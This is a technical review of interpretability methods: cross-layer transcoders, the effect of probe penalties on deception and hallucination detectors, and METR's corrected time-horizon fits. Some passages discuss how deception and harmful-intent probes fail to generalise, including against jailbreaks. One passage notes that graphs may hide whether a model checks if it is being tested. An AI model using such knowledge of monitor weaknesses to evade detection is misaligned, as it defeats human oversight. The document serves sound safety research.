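Their case study uses the MIT licence, a standard text attached to much open-source software, which contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" with near certainty. Using per-layer transcoders, they found two groups of late latents behind this prediction. One group promoted forms of the word "sell", and the other fired on lists of present-tense verbs and promoted more such verbs. On this account, the model applies general grammar and adds a correction from memory.

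The grammar latents also fired outside the licence, activating on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing them changed the model's prediction from "sell" to "selling", and in an invented licence it shifted predictions towards words such as "publishing" and "printing".

The CLT had no counterpart to these latents. In its graph, a "sell" latent and a latent for the commas in this particular list were connected mainly to latents in the first two layers. Those early latents encoded individual tokens or fired on almost everything. A researcher with only that graph would conclude that the model had memorised the passage. The suppression experiment is decent evidence that the model uses the grammar latents' directions, but the per-layer account could still be wrong about the rest of the circuit. The ICML 2026 abstract still calls the evidence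 from real models preliminary.

Two other groups have found signs that CLTs reorganise computations. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined public CLTs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The larger the share of a latent's output that went to later layers, the less the latent resembled any single neuron in the model (the correlations between share and resemblance ranged from −0.59 to −0.93). They take this to hint that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful, though a latent could also capture something real that is spread over many neurons.

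In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire tested a CLT on a task where earlier researchers had already identified the relevant neurons. GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", and certain neurons promote years later than the starting year and suppress earlier ones. The most influential CLT latent promoted large numbers regardless of the starting year, so it could promote 62 even when the starting year was 90. Another contributed only for starting years between 6 and 14. The CLT seems to have split a general comparison into pieces, although the latents may behave more like the neurons together than individually.

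### Memorising what the model did not memorise

A transcoder can learn the wrong mechanism even within one layer. Olah showed this with a network that computes absolute values, which takes two neurons for each input:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A transcoder trained on random sparse inputs recovered these neurons almost exactly. Olah then made one input, p, recur in about 5% of the training data. The input p had a 1 in each of its first three positions and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder learned a latent that fired on p and output all of p, and it rotated the latents for those three positions so that they no longer fired on p. The network processes p like any other input, so only the transcoder had memorised it.

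Olah varied the amount of repetition and the weight of the sparsity penalty, and found that their product determined whether such latents formed. The product matters because it roughly sets how much memorising p lowers the average penalty. The general solution needs three active latents on p, while the memorised one needs only one. If p makes up a fraction r of the data and each active latent adds λ to the penalty, the average reduction is 2rλ.

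This could matter for the MIT licence example, since the licence appears word for word in much software. Training a transcoder on such text favours memorising it, whether or not the model did. A safety team checking whether a model has memorised the answers to a test would face the same problem. A latent that fires on exactly one test question would be weak evidence that the model memorised the answer if the question also appeared often in the transcoder's training data.

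### Possible repairs

The most direct fix for CLTs is to add the lengths of a latent's decoders instead of taking the length of the joined decoders. Without tanh, a second decoder would then add as much penalty as a new latent. With tanh, the total penalty in the example above rises only from 0.76 to 0.96, so the second decoder still adds about a quarter as much as a new latent. A penalty that only counts active latents wouldn't change at all. In an informal trial on Qwen 3 models, adding the lengths made little difference to how latents were spread over the layers. Lange and colleagues also suggest letting each latent write only to the next few layers, for example five. This would rule out the longest shortcuts and reduce the compute needed for training, but it would also split up some concepts that do persist across many layers.

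Olah's proposal is to compare how the original and the transcoder respond to small changes in the input. The Jacobian is the table of these responses, with one entry for each pair of an input and an output. At p, raising the first input from 1 to 1.1 raises only the first output of the absolute-value network. A memorising latent that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and writes the result to all three outputs is also correct at p, but the same change raises all three outputs by 0.1. Jacobian matching adds a penalty for the difference:

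‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

The full tables would take a lot of compute to calculate, so Olah nudges the input in a random direction and compares the two responses. This gives the same penalty on average, up to a constant. In the toy problem, it removed the memorising latent but left some others slightly rotated.

The method should in principle penalise the XOR shortcut too, because when the answer is true, the second-layer neuron responds to small changes in e, f, g and h, while the CLT has no active second-layer latent to respond to them. But Olah tested the method on only a single layer.

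Jacobian matching has limits even there. A transcoder can get the right slopes artificially by learning latents that have large weights but are barely active, which add little to the sparsity penalty. The tanh penalty reduces this incentive. A perfect match may also be undesirable. If a model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, its Jacobian contains one large component for the feature and nine small ones that are side effects of the sharing. A transcoder that matched the Jacobian perfectly would reproduce those nine components too, even though they are noise.

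The Jacobian can be used as a test as well as a penalty. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobians of MLPs in Gemma 3 4B with those of per-layer transcoders and found a similarity of about 0.3, where 1 would be a perfect match. Almost all of that similarity came from latents that closely resembled individual neurons. In the layer they examined most closely, the remaining latents alone had a similarity of only about 0.05. Per-layer transcoders are therefore not a reliable standard for judging CLTs.

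Larger dictionaries may not help. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues found that transcoders' Jacobians seemed to match the original less well as the transcoders grew. They propose replacing latents with a sparse set of linear transformations, each of which can act on many directions at once. In early tests, these matched the original Jacobian substantially better at the same sparsity, but they are harder to interpret and make attribution graphs more unwieldy.

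### Does a missing step matter?

One objection to the XOR experiment is that a single-layer network could compute the same function, so a shallow account may be good enough if it predicts the model's behavior on new inputs. Lange and colleagues reply that two circuits can agree on every input and still work differently, as two methods of multiplication do, and that a CLT is meant to show which one the model uses. A critic who cares only about predictions could accept this and still consider the shallow account good enough.

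The XOR network suggests that the two concerns often coincide. Suppose a = 2, b = −2, c = 1 and d = 1. Since c and d are equal, the answer should be false. But e is 3, so i = 3 − 1 = 2, and the network answers true. A lookup table for the 16 ordinary inputs gives no reason to expect this failure, but anyone who knew about the two steps could predict it, because the second neuron only checks whether a sum exceeds 1.

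Another objection is that the licence example may only show that one CLT missed one latent. Lange and colleagues reply that they expect the loss to make CLTs miss middle-layer latents, and that they are working on more cases. A single case can't settle this, because a CLT of limited size will miss some latents for reasons unrelated to depth.

CLTs don't skip every step. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses an experiment in which researchers used a CLT to find a Texas latent and replaced it with a California one, after which the original model answered "Sacramento". Because the original model gave the answer, the experiment is a partly independent check on the CLT. Ameisen and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.72 between the influence of one latent on another in their graphs and the effect of removing the first latent from the original model.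 Predictions of an intervention's effects were reasonably good a few layers later and much worse many layers later.

These experiments can confirm a step in the graph, but they can't reveal one that the CLT left out. Ameisen and colleagues noticed a possible omission in the Copenhagen example. The per-layer graph showed Copenhagen and Denmark latents repeatedly reinforcing each other, and the CLT graph did not.

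A step missing from a graph is therefore weak evidence that the model skips it. Suppose an auditor asks whether, before refusing a harmful request, a model considers if it is being tested. A graph that runs directly from the request to the refusal would suggest that it doesn't, but the CLT may have merged that step into its early latents. Similarly, a graph that resembles a lookup table could lead a developer to expect a model to fail on new problems when it actually reasons through them.

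A more direct check is to intervene on the original model between these layers. If later layers only strengthen a concept that an early layer already computed, blocking what passes from one layer to the next should leave the behaviour largely intact. If the behaviour breaks, the later layers were probably using an intermediate result, and a graph that omits it is incomplete.

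## How do penalties change what a linear probe finds?

A linear probe trained to detect a property such as deception gives each entry of the activation a weight, and the weights form a direction in activation space. Researchers sometimes add that direction to activations to steer the model, or treat it as how the model represents the property. These uses are riskier than detection, because probes trained with different penalties can detect a property about equally well but have very different directions.

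### From a difference of means to an inverse covariance

Let x be an activation and y its label, +1 for deceptive and −1 for honest. A logistic probe has weights w and an offset b, and training minimises

average of log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

The first term is small when the score w·x + b is large and has the same sign as the label. At the minimum the slope with respect to w is zero, which gives

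w = (1/λ) × average of (q y x)

where q is the probability that the probe assigns to the wrong label for each example.

When λ is very large, the weights are close to zero, so every example gets nearly the same score. If the classes are balanced, the offset is close to zero too, and q is about ½ for every example. The average of yx is half the difference between the class means, so

w ≈ (deceptive mean − honest mean) / (4λ)

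A stronger penalty keeps shrinking the weights, but their direction settles on the difference of means.

With a weak penalty, q varies, and the examples that the probe finds hard have the most influence. Suppose that each class follows a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance matrix Σ, the table of how the entries vary together. The logarithm of the ratio of the two densities is then linear in x, because the quadratic terms cancel, and its weights are

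Σ⁻¹ × (deceptive mean − honest mean)

An unpenalised logistic probe finds this direction if it has enough data, as *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) proves.

Suppose activations have two entries, and within each class both entries have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. The deceptive class has a mean that is higher by 1 in the first entry and the same in the second, so the difference of means is (1, 0). Multiplying this difference by the inverse of the within-class covariance gives the direction (1, −0.9), which is 42 degrees from the difference of means.

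The second entry carries no information about deception by itself, but it shares most of its noise with the first. Subtracting 0.9 of it cuts the variance of the score from 1 to 0.19 and leaves the gap between the classes unchanged. The AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random deceptive example above a random honest one, rises from 0.76 to 0.95. (Guessing gives 0.5.)

Researchers often rescale every activation entry to unit variance before training the probe. The strong-penalty limit then applies to the rescaled entries, so the weight on each original entry is proportional to that entry's difference of means divided by its variance.

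### Is there one deception direction?

Adding (1, 0) to the average honest activation gives the average deceptive one. Adding (1, −0.9) also lowers the second entry, which has the same mean in both classes. Because the two entries normally rise and fall together, the result is unlike the activations the model usually produces, and any change in behaviour might be due to that. In this example, the weakly penalised direction is better for detecting deception and the strongly penalised one is better for steering.

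The penalty can also change the result of a common test of whether a concept has a single direction. Researchers remove the probe's direction from every activation and train a new probe on what is left. If they remove (1, 0), only the second entry remains, and the new probe does no better than chance. If they remove (1, −0.9), the new probe still reaches an AUROC of about 0.63. Although both results come from the same data, the first suggests that deception lies along one direction and the second suggests that it is spread over several.

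Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, ran the first version of this test on factual and hallucinated answers (a hallucination is a plausible but false statement). When they removed the difference of means, the AUROC fell to 0.499, and they concluded that this direction is necessary for detection. But the same drop would happen with almost any data, because once the class means are equal, w = 0 minimises the loss for every λ and a logistic probe gives every answer the same score. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) removed linear directions one after another and found that this did not uniformly destroy the deception signal, which suggests a partly distributed representation.

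In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which features a truth probe relies on, and found that the answer depended on the penalty. They trained logistic probes on Gemma 2 9B with no penalty and with three penalty strengths, then compared the 30 features with the largest weights in each probe. Training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100%, but the overlaps they report mean that the lightest penalty kept about 23 of the unpenalised probe's top 30 features, the middle one 18 and the heaviest only 4. They replaced the logistic probe with a truth direction that has no penalty to set.

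Fixing the direction did not show which features the model uses. Tiwari and colleagues told the model to judge factual statements deceptively, then removed 16 dictionary features at a time. Removing the 16 that aligned best with the truth direction changed 6.1% of the answers. Removing another 16, chosen partly for how strongly they fired, changed 17.6%, almost as many as removing the whole direction (18.1%). Removing truth features did not make the model honest. In one test, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "true" to "false", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

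### The case for a strong penalty

The inverse covariance is hard to estimate. An activation with 4,000 entries has a covariance matrix with about eight million distinct values, and researchers may have only a few thousand labelled examples. An L2 penalty keeps the probe from relying on badly estimated correlations.

Lee and colleagues compared linear probes on three datasets and three models with seven or eight billion parameters. The difference of means gave an average AUROC of 0.834. An unpenalised logistic probe reached 0.928, and one with a strong L2 penalty reached 0.952, matching or beating twelve more complicated designs. The best of these probes therefore lay between the unpenalised probe and the difference of means, since it was strongly penalised but still used some of the correlations. The penalised probe's AUROC fell to 0.790 when they first rescaled the activations to remove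 all correlations, a step that amplifies directions with little variance.

These scores come from held-out examples from the same datasets, so they show that the penalty reduces overfitting. They are weaker evidence that it helps a probe detect kinds of deception missing from its training data.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied that harder problem in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. They used a design from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, in which the same factual statement appears as the response under both an instruction to be honest and an instruction to be deceptive, and the probe learns to tell the two sets of activations apart. They varied the L2 penalty and found that λ = 1 worked best on rescaled activations.

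They also trained 2,000 probes to see what affects performance. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance, the layer 2.7%, the training facts 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. The breakdown did not include the penalty, so its share is unknown. Across ten deception datasets, the original instructions gave an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single alternative gave 0.721. Picking the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results gave 0.797. Probes trained directly on examples from the test dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Most of the shortfall therefore came from a mismatch between training and test data, which a better λ is unlikely to fix.

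Misuse detectors also have difficulty when the data changes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that this remains a hard problem for both probes and other classifiers that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, though probes usefully complement the other classifiers.

### How a sparse probe chooses among similar neurons

An L1 penalty sets most of a probe's weights to zero, so researchers can name the neurons that remain. A k-sparse probe does the same by allowing at most k nonzero weights. When neurons are correlated, which of them keep nonzero weights can be close to arbitrary.

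Suppose two neurons have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, and correlations of 0.52 and 0.50 with the label. To keep the arithmetic simple, we fit the probe by least squares, with all variables rescaled to unit variance and half the mean squared error as the loss. With an L1 penalty of λ = 0.4, soft thresholding gives the first neuron a weight of 0.52 − 0.4 = 0.12. The second neuron gets a nonzero weight only if its remaining correlation with the label is above 0.4. That correlation is 0.50 − 0.9 × 0.12 = 0.392, so the second neuron's weight is zero. An L2 penalty with the same λ gives the two neurons weights of 0.24 and 0.20.

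If the second neuron had the higher correlation with the label in a new sample, L1 would select only that neuron. A gap of 0.02 between the correlations can easily reverse with a few hundred examples. Someone who saw only the L1 result would conclude that the important neuron had changed, even though both neurons were informative in both samples.

A small selected set shows that a few neurons are enough to predict the label, but not that the model stores the concept in them, because hundreds of others might have done just as well. In Lee and colleagues' data, 200 entries of the activation, about 5%, recovered 98.3% of the full AUROC. But 100 entries chosen at random still reached 0.840, and the top-20 lists from different parts of the data had only four entries in common.

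In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) developed k-sparse probing of language models and warned about this limitation. They looked for over 100 features in seven Pythia models and refitted each probe on the neurons it had selected. Some neurons looked very specific, such as one that fired on French text. Zeroing a single such neuron raised the prediction loss on French by 8% in the smallest model, but by only 0.2% in a model about a hundred times larger.

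Gurnee and colleagues note that a sparse probe may leave out important neurons that duplicate the selected ones. They address this by removing the selected neurons and probing again, repeating until nothing useful is left. They also found neurons that distinguished "social security" almost perfectly from phrases that shared only one of its words, but that fired on many unrelated phrases too. No single neuron identified the phrase reliably, but the sum of three neurons' activations did.

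### Are there hallucination neurons?

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) used an L1 probe to look for neurons associated with hallucination. They sampled ten answers to each trivia question and kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. For each neuron, they divided the size of its contribution to the layer's output by the size of the whole output. They then trained the probe to separate the key words of false answers from those of correct answers, and from the filler words in both. They called the neurons with positive weights H-Neurons.

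They set the penalty strength λ to maximise the sum of the probe's accuracy on held-out data and the model's accuracy on trivia with the selected neurons switched off. Switching off many neurons tends to damage a model, so the second term favours small sets. The result is therefore sparse partly because of how they chose λ.

H-Neurons made up less than 0.1% of the neurons in each of six models. In Gemma 3 4B, a probe on them classified 76.9% of trivia answers correctly, compared with 62.0% for a probe on the same number of random neurons. H-Neurons also did better on biomedical questions and, in five of the six models, on questions about invented things. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, where H-Neurons scored 43.1% on invented things and random neurons scored 50.6%.

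Gao and colleagues then multiplied the H-Neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading context, back down when a user objected and comply with harmful requests, though the increase was not steady in every model. They concluded that the neurons drive a general tendency to comply with the user.

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search on Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. Probes with only two to nine neurons again detected hallucinations, with AUROCs between 0.61 and 0.97. The researchers then checked how much the choice of neurons in Gemma depended on the method:

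| Questions | Neurons selected | Correlation above 0.7 with an unselected neuron | Overlap between resampled datasets | Share also in the L2 probe's top list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General trivia | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 10% |
| Biomedical | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| Web searches | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

The overlap between two selected sets is the number of neurons in both divided by the number in at least one, averaged over pairs of resamples. Most of the selected neurons had close substitutes, and resampling the data changed the selection considerably. No neuron was selected for all three kinds of question. Yet a probe trained on any one kind detected hallucinations in the other two better than chance, as expected if many neurons carry the signal.

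The interventions had small effects. Switching off the selected neurons lowered Gemma's trivia accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, while switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. Cavus and colleagues take this as confirming that the selected neurons have a causal effect. But if those neurons caused hallucinations, switching them off should have raised accuracy. The test also differed from the original because it included neurons with negative weights and measured accuracy instead of compliance. Cavus and colleagues propose, but have not run, a better control that switches off unselected neurons that correlate with the selected ones. If that had the same effect, there would be no reason to single out the original set.

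### Controlling false discoveries

With hundreds of candidates, a sparse probe can also select some that have no real connection with the label. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, limits such errors with knockoffs, a method from statistics. For each latent in a dictionary, the method generates an artificial latent with the same pattern of correlations but no connection with the label beyond what the real latents already provide. An L1 logistic probe is then fitted to the real and artificial latents together, and each real latent gets a score:

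W = |weight of the real latent| − |weight of its knockoff|

A latent that adds no information is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. The number of latents with W at or below −t is therefore an estimate of how many uninformative latents have W at or above t. The method selects latents above the smallest t for which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

where q is the share of false discoveries that the researcher will accept on average.

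Enkhbayar applied the knockoff method to 512 latents from Pythia-70m, using film reviews labeled positive or negative. With q = 0.1, the method selected 129 latents, of which about 13 at most should be false on average. This guarantee depends on generating knockoffs from the right distribution. Enkhbayar used a Gaussian, which fits only roughly because latents are never negative and often exactly zero.

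Enkhbayar also concludes that the other 75% of latents carry no relevant signal, but knockoffs can't show that a concept is confined to the selected latents. The method limits false inclusions, but an informative latent can fail the test because there is too little data or because another latent carries the same information. If two latents were exact copies, neither would add anything to the other, so both would count as uninformative however well they predicted the label.

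### Dictionary latents against whole activations

Sparse probes might work better on dictionary latents than on neurons if each latent represents one concept. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 classification tasks, such as recognising politicians or ungrammatical sentences. For each task, they trained an L1 logistic probe on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the classes. They compared these probes with others trained on the whole activation of Gemma 2 9B, including an L2 logistic probe. They chose each logistic probe's penalty strength, λ, from ten values spanning ten orders of magnitude, so a badly chosen λ is unlikely to explain the result.

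Kantamneni and colleagues used validation data to choose a method for each of 113 tasks. They chose a dictionary probe for 14 tasks, and average performance on new data was slightly lower than when they left dictionary probes out. In a direct comparison, dictionary probes did better only 2.2% of the time. The researchers had expected these probes to help when data were scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong, but found no consistent advantage there either.

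The dictionary probes' share of wins rose to 19.6% when they used each latent's highest activation over the whole text instead of its activation on the last token. It fell to 8.7% once the whole-activation probes could also combine information from several tokens. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a post about the project, describes this as a pattern in which promising results repeatedly disappeared when the researchers found a stronger baseline.

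In a task closer to safety monitoring, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to detect harmful intent in users' requests. Some requests were disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The team built 4,046 training examples from a set of harmful requests and a set of ordinary instructions. The final test used 3,850 examples from other datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

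A linear probe on the whole activation reached a nearly perfect AUROC of 0.999 on the new datasets. The best single latent failed to fit even the training data. Probes on about 20 latents fit the training data and worked on similar examples, but they did clearly worse than the whole-activation probe on the new datasets. The team had expected them to do better there, because a probe with few latents should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns.

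The limit on the number of latents explains only part of this. Smith and colleagues got similar results whether they selected latents by the difference of class means or with an L1 penalty followed by an unpenalised refit, so shrinkage of the probe's weights is not the cause. They also trained a linear probe on the dictionary's full reconstruction, with no limit on the number of latents. Its AUROC was 0.048 lower than the ordinary probe's on the new datasets but only 0.002 lower on similar examples. So the dictionary had lost some information that mattered for generalisation even before any latents were selected. Further training on conversations reduced the 0.048 gap to 0.039.

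The dictionary's own sparsity penalty may cause some of that loss, but these experiments can't separate it from other causes of reconstruction error. Latents can also fail to match the concept, for example through absorption. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 in French, because it did not fire on the French translation. Even a perfect dictionary might need many latents to represent harmful intent, because harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts.

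Dictionaries did help the team check the data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, which revealed that only the harmless set contained questions. The team corrected this and similar flaws before the comparison, so the ordinary probe benefited from the dictionary too. Kantamneni and colleagues used dictionaries to find similar flaws in their own datasets, but could also find them with ordinary probes.

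After these results and similar ones from other groups, the DeepMind team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders lower priority and turned to other work, including comparing models and studying models trained to deceive. It kept using dictionaries to explore unexplained behaviour and recommended linear probes for low-compute monitoring. Two of its members, McDougall and Conmy, still published the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries later in 2025.

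## How did a slope penalty change METR's time horizons?

METR's time horizon, a widely cited measure of AI progress, is based on a curve of success against task length. The curve had an L2 penalty, but in March 2026 METR concluded that the penalty was a mistake and removed its effect. Linear probes also have an L2 penalty, which the researchers who train them usually know about and tune.

Kwa, West and colleagues proposed time horizons in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) because benchmark scores are hard to interpret and most benchmarks soon become too easy to separate new models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Length here is the time a skilled person needs for the task, and the model is usually much faster. Kwa and colleagues estimated a horizon of about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found that the horizon of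 the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Forecasters extrapolate this trend to estimate when AI could do tasks that take a person a month. Many developers have also committed to choosing safeguards based on measured capabilities, so errors in these measurements can affect safety.

### Fitting the curve

METR's tasks range from recognising a shell script among four file names, which takes a person three seconds, to speeding up a financial testing tool with custom GPU code, which takes eight hours or so. Each model attempts each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its results:

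p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon and β is the slope. When t = h, the bracket is zero and p is ½. The formula is easier to read as odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure:

odds of success = (h/t)^β

With β = 1, a task half as long has twice the odds of success. An 80% chance means odds of 4, so

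80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon when β is 1, and only a sixteenth when β is ½.

METR meant to choose the h and β that make the observed results most likely. In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry explained that the fit had instead maximised

C × Σ w [S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p)] − β²

with C = 10. S is the model's observed success rate on a task, and the weight w reduces the influence of large families of similar tasks. The sum measures how well the curve fits. C multiplies the fit and not the penalty, so it works like 1/λ, and a larger C means a weaker penalty. METR's correction raised C to 100,000, which leaves the penalty in the code but makes its effect negligible.

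### Why a shallower curve moves the horizon

A slope of zero would mean that models do as well on day-long tasks as on one-minute tasks. The penalty pulled every curve's slope slightly towards zero. It didn't apply to h, so the fit could still shift each curve left or right until its average predicted success matched the observed average. Each curve therefore pivoted around a point somewhere in the middle of the data, and the horizon moved because it usually lies to one side of that point.

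An example with invented numbers, not METR's data, illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose that a strong model succeeds on 90% of one-hour tasks and 70% of four-hour tasks. The log odds are 2.20 and 0.85, and log 4 is 1.39, so the slope is (2.20 − 0.85)/1.39, or about 0.97. The curve reaches 50%, the time horizon, at about 9.5 hours. If the slope is 10% smaller and the curve stays fixed at two hours, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, the horizon rises to about 11.4 hours, although the model hasn't completed any more tasks.

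A weak model that succeeds on 30% of one-hour tasks and 10% of four-hour tasks has the same slope, but its horizon moves the other way:

| Invented example | Original slope | Slope reduced by 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model, 50% horizon | 9.5 hours | 11.4 hours |
| Strong model, 80% horizon | 2.3 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Weak model, 50% horizon | 25 minutes | 21 minutes |
| Weak model, 80% horizon | 6.1 minutes | 4.3 minutes |

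If m is the midpoint and L is the logarithm of the odds there, then

log h = log m + L/β

A smaller β increases the distance between m and h. L is positive for the strong model, so its horizon rises, and negative for the weak one, so its horizon falls. A model that succeeds on half of the tasks at the midpoint has L = 0, so its horizon doesn't change. The 80% horizon falls whenever success at the midpoint is below 80%. The strong model's success rate there is 82%, only slightly above that threshold, so its 80% horizon hardly changes.

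### How large was the error?

Barry found that the penalty in METR's results had raised the 50% horizons of strong models, tended to lower those of weak ones, and had less effect on those in between. After the correction, recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%. The 80% horizons had generally been too low for all models, with larger errors for earlier ones.

After the correction, the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, the longest of any model at the time, was 11 hours 59 minutes. A 20% drop to 12 hours would mean a starting estimate of 15 hours, so the penalty can have added about three hours at most. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the same model.

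That interval doesn't account for the error, although it is wide enough to make the error look minor. METR calculates its intervals by repeatedly resampling the tasks and attempts and refitting the curve. If every refit includes the same penalty, the whole interval shifts along with the estimate.

Barry also estimated how much other choices affect the results:

| Source of error or uncertainty | Effect on 50% horizons | Effect on 80% horizons |
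|---|---|---|
| Removing the slope penalty | Recent models fall by up to 20% | Generally rise |
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of 2 either way | Not given separately |
| Shape of the curve | Recent models fall by up to 35% | Rise by up to 100% |
| Leaving out public tasks | Usually 5–10% either way, but Opus 4.6 falls by 40% | Most recent models fall |
| Noise in task lengths | Best models might fall by about 30% (0–60%) | Might rise by about 20% (0–50%) |

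The existing confidence intervals reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. Opus 4.6's time horizon fell so far without the public tasks because the model had done very well on a handful of them, mostly long machine-learning problems. Anthropic told METR it hadn't trained on them, and Barry suspects the drop just shows how much a few tasks can matter.

### Other reasons for a shallow slope

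Even without the penalty, METR's slopes may be too shallow. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but language models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial. A single failure to which the curve assigns a probability of one in a thousand greatly lowers the likelihood, so the fit flattens the whole curve to give such failures a higher probability.

Barry tested this by changing every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. This strictly improved Opus 4.6's record, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the changed data allowed a steeper curve. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa pointed out that, with a two-parameter curve, a model that gets better at very hard tasks can also end up with a lower 80% horizon.

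Some alternative curves are less sensitive to failures on easy tasks. One multiplies the predicted probabilities by 0.995, so that no task has a predicted success rate of 100%. Another replaces the logistic curve with one that approaches 100% much more slowly, and others minimise squared error or let the data determine the shape. Among the reasonable methods, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of 2. Other models varied less because their horizons were further from the upper end of the task suite, which has no tasks longer than 30 hours.

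Errors in the human times are harder to correct. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. The times for the longest tasks are mainly guesses. In the January 2026 version of the suite, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The longest recorded times are also more likely to be overestimates, because overestimating a task's time makes it more likely to rank among the longest. This probably inflates the horizons of the strongest models. Capping all task lengths at eight hours lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10% to 15%.

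Other corrections to the human times would raise the horizons. METR averages only successful human attempts, and ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. The remaining errors may therefore not all bias the horizons in the same direction.

### Was zero the wrong target?

A penalty can be worth its bias if it reduces variance enough, and METR's curves had variance to reduce. Each model's slope comes from its own results on about 230 tasks, and an error in the slope becomes a larger error in the horizon when the horizon is far from most of the data. But Barry saw no good reason to pull slopes towards zero, since nobody expects task length to be irrelevant. Pulling them towards their average made more sense. In its simplest form, that means replacing β² with

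(β − average β)²

As the weight on this penalty grows, the slopes become more alike, and in the limit all models share one.

Barry used cross-validation to choose the penalty's weight, holding out one family of tasks at a time. Predictions kept improving as the penalty grew stronger. In the limiting case, where all models share one slope, the error was the lowest of all the curves tested, whether Barry scored predictions by squared error or by likelihood. This suggests that the differences between models' fitted slopes were mostly noise.

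Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, confirmed this with data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They scored predictions on held-out task families in 12 ways, and the common slope predicted better than separate slopes on 11. The exception was one of the three scores that focus on the 50% horizon, METR's headline number, so the advantage is a little less certain for that number than for success rates in general.

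The choice of target had a larger effect on Opus 4.6 than the original mistake. Barry's figures imply that the common slope gives it a horizon of a little over 8 hours, about 30% below the corrected estimate. The common slope also seems less sensitive to noise in task lengths. Barry added extra noise to the lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to guess the horizons with no noise. This lowered the estimate with separate slopes by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, and the estimate with a common slope by only 6%, to 7 hours 51 minutes. The gap between the two estimates shrank from more than three hours to 13 minutes. Barry warns against relying on these numbers, because the same amount of extra noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

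The common slope makes the 80% horizon the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model, about a fifth in Barry's fit. If a developer made a model much more reliable on short tasks but no better on long ones, the fit could not show this as a steeper curve. Someone who mainly wants to know how reliable a model is would do better to look directly at its success rates on short tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian kept the common slope but used extra parameters to replace log t with a flexible function of log t, also shared by all models. Its shape shows that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Progress from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This model and a more elaborate version both scored better than the straight line on all 12 measures. Barry's flexible curves,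 fitted separately for each model, had not beaten the common slope. Sharing the curve's shape moved some estimates for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes outside METR's 95% intervals, but made almost no difference for the strongest models.

### Did any trend or risk claim change?

METR publishes its results on a page titled *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The page's list of updates records the correction in one line, dated 3 March 2026, and includes no revision of the growth trend or of any risk assessment.

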